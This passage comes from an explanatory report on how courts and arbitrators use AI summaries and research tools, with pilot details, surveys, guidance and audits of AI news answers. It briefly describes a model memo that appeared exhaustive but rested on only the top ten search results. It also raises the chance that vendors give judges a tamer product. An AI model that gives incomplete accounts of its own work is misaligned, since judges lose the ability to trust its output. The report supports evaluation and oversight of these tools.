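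Guidance for arbitrators mostly concerns responsibility for the decision. Bloomberg reports that the association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. In February 2026, Bloomberg also reported that California was moving to become the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) says the court's ruling set out guidelines for using AI to draft awards and, by extension, judgments. An arbitrator could comply with a ban on delegation and decide every issue personally, but still rely on a summary that left out one side's best answer.

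### Two California courts try an AI clerk

Judges in Los Angeles and lawyers who work for the court in Riverside are testing software from Learned Hand, a company that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk. CalMatters reported this in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), based on interviews and documents it obtained from the courts.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
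|---|---|---|
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Legal research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |
| Cost | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Expansion | Contract includes a plan to test criminal, family and probate cases | No criteria set |

A motion is a request for the judge to make a particular order. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. This offers some protection against a bad summary, because a lawyer who finds an argument missing can raise it at the hearing. Lawyers can't do this with a research memo if, like a bench memo, it isn't shared with them.

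Litigants may not know that a court has used the software on their case. Both courts' policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely by generative AI, so a judge who reads an AI summary and then writes the ruling would apparently have nothing to disclose. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether litigants knew their cases were used in the tests. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, separately from live cases, but the contract also permits tests on live cases.

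Learned Hand says it tests its product for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on it in May 2026. The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter and says it applies the standards it expects of law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and "neutral and judge-ready writing". Neutral writing is a weak test on its own, since the 200-word summary of the building dispute is also neutral in tone. Riverside's chief executive said his staff were "kicking the tires" to find out whether the tool helps them.

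Motions that judges have already decided are good material for a fair test of AI summaries. The court has both sides' briefs, so an evaluator could list each side's arguments and count how many appear in the summary, then repeat the test with the briefs in the opposite order. The evaluator shouldn't use the judge's ruling as the answer key, because that would reward the software for omitting arguments the judge rejected.

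The contract allows the court to use the tool for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court says it has no plans to do so, but two senior judges said at a lunch in March that the tool could one day help with these petitions. One judge who was there told CalMatters that courts might treat the software's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. Another judge would not trust the tool even to summarize such a petition.

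These petitions would be a hard test for any summarizer. A deputy public defender told CalMatters that they can depend on words with racial undertones, which she thinks AI can't understand. Whether or not she is right, a summary that paraphrased a prosecutor's words neutrally could remove the words at issue.

### Individual judges and their guidance

A few judges have disclosed their own use of AI. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute about the disclosure of documents, the English tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall said that he had used AI to summarize the papers. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had satisfied himself that they were accurate, and had not used AI for legal research. He considered the case suitable because he was deciding a procedural question from written submissions and did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

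Official guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarizing long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, with an instruction to check that the summary is accurate. It doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work. Checking a summary sentence by sentence would not reveal that it had left out one side's reply to the other, but a judge who had read both submissions in full would probably notice. Reading the submissions before the summary is therefore safer than starting with the summary and looking up its sentences.

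Surveys measure how many judges use AI, but not how it affects their view of a case. In 2026, Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, and 112 responded. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* reports that about 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. With so few responses, the 60% figure could be off by about nine percentage points from chance alone, and by more if judges interested in AI were more willing to respond.

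Ho and Martin report that about 20% of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it and nearly a quarter had no official policy. The judges were more likely to use AI built into legal research products than general chatbots. In July 2025, a federal judiciary task force issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, but the guidance is not public. A litigant in federal court may therefore be unable to find out whether the judge is allowed to use an AI summary of the case or has used one.

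### A test environment that courts control

Ho and Martin argue that judges now have poor choices: avoid the most capable models, try them through personal accounts under consumer terms, or rely on products from legal publishers. They propose an "AI playground", a secure service run by the judiciary in which judges and their staff could try models from several companies.

The service could begin with public records only. Judges would send the same question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with ordinary research and known outcomes. The service would record the model version behind each answer, since an update can change the result. Contracts would bar the AI companies from keeping the judges' data or training on it.

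One argument for judicial control is that AI companies have conflicts of interest. They are parties to lawsuits, and a company that could see a judge's prompts might adjust its arguments. A company could also give judges a tamer product than other customers get. Ho and Martin compare this to Uber's practice of identifying police regulators and showing them a version of its app full of cars that never arrived.

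The cost looks manageable. Stanford University runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. It spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models. By comparison, South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own model for sentencing.

One of Ho and Martin's demonstrations shows why access to the intermediate steps matters for summaries. They asked Claude Fable 5 whether a US environmental agency had adequately answered objections to its repeal of a set of regulations. The public file contained 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes, the model searched the file, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a structured memo with precise citations. Only a review of its searches showed that it had fetched just the top ten results for each. If the searches had missed a distinct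 objection from a single environmental group, a judge reading the memo would not have known.

In another demonstration, a model wrote questions for judges to ask at a hearing and divided them among the issues in proportion to the space each issue took up in the briefs. Ho and Martin note that judges often want to ask about what the parties avoided. If models summarize briefs the same way, they give each issue space according to its share of the record, even though no one chose that standard.

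A playground would let judges find such faults, but they would still need to know which faults to look for. A judge who compares two fluent memos may prefer the better-written one. To test balance, the court would need to prepare some cases in advance, with a list of each side's points and the answer to each accusation. It could reuse these lists whenever a company released a new model.

### What journalists found in AI answers about the news

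*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest check of AI systems in public use. Journalists from 22 public service media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organizations where possible, then rated about 3,000 answers.

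| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion not separated from fact, or not attributed | 6% |

Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%. Most of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had problems in 72% of answers and each of the others in fewer than 25%. Sourcing problems included missing references and links to pages that did not support the claim. Readers would normally follow a link to check whether the other side replied, so a bad link makes an omission harder to discover.

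The 6% rate for opinion and attribution could well be higher for contested subjects, because some of the questions were simple factual ones with no opposing sides. Missing context is closer to omission, though it also covers background that neither side disputes.

The raters were journalists judging how assistants used their own organizations' work, and broadcasters have a commercial and political interest in how these products treat the news. This is a reason for some caution about borderline ratings, but it matters less for errors anyone could verify, such as a broken link or a wrong date.

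The assistants also chose their own sources, so an assistant that left out a reply may never have found it. The 2026 audit of AI browsers avoided this by giving each tool a particular article to summarize. The European study tested versions from the middle of 2025, which newer models have replaced, so its percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. Its method would still work if journalists asked current assistants about lawsuits that several outlets had covered, gave them the same articles each time, and counted the accusations that appeared without the reply printed in those articles.
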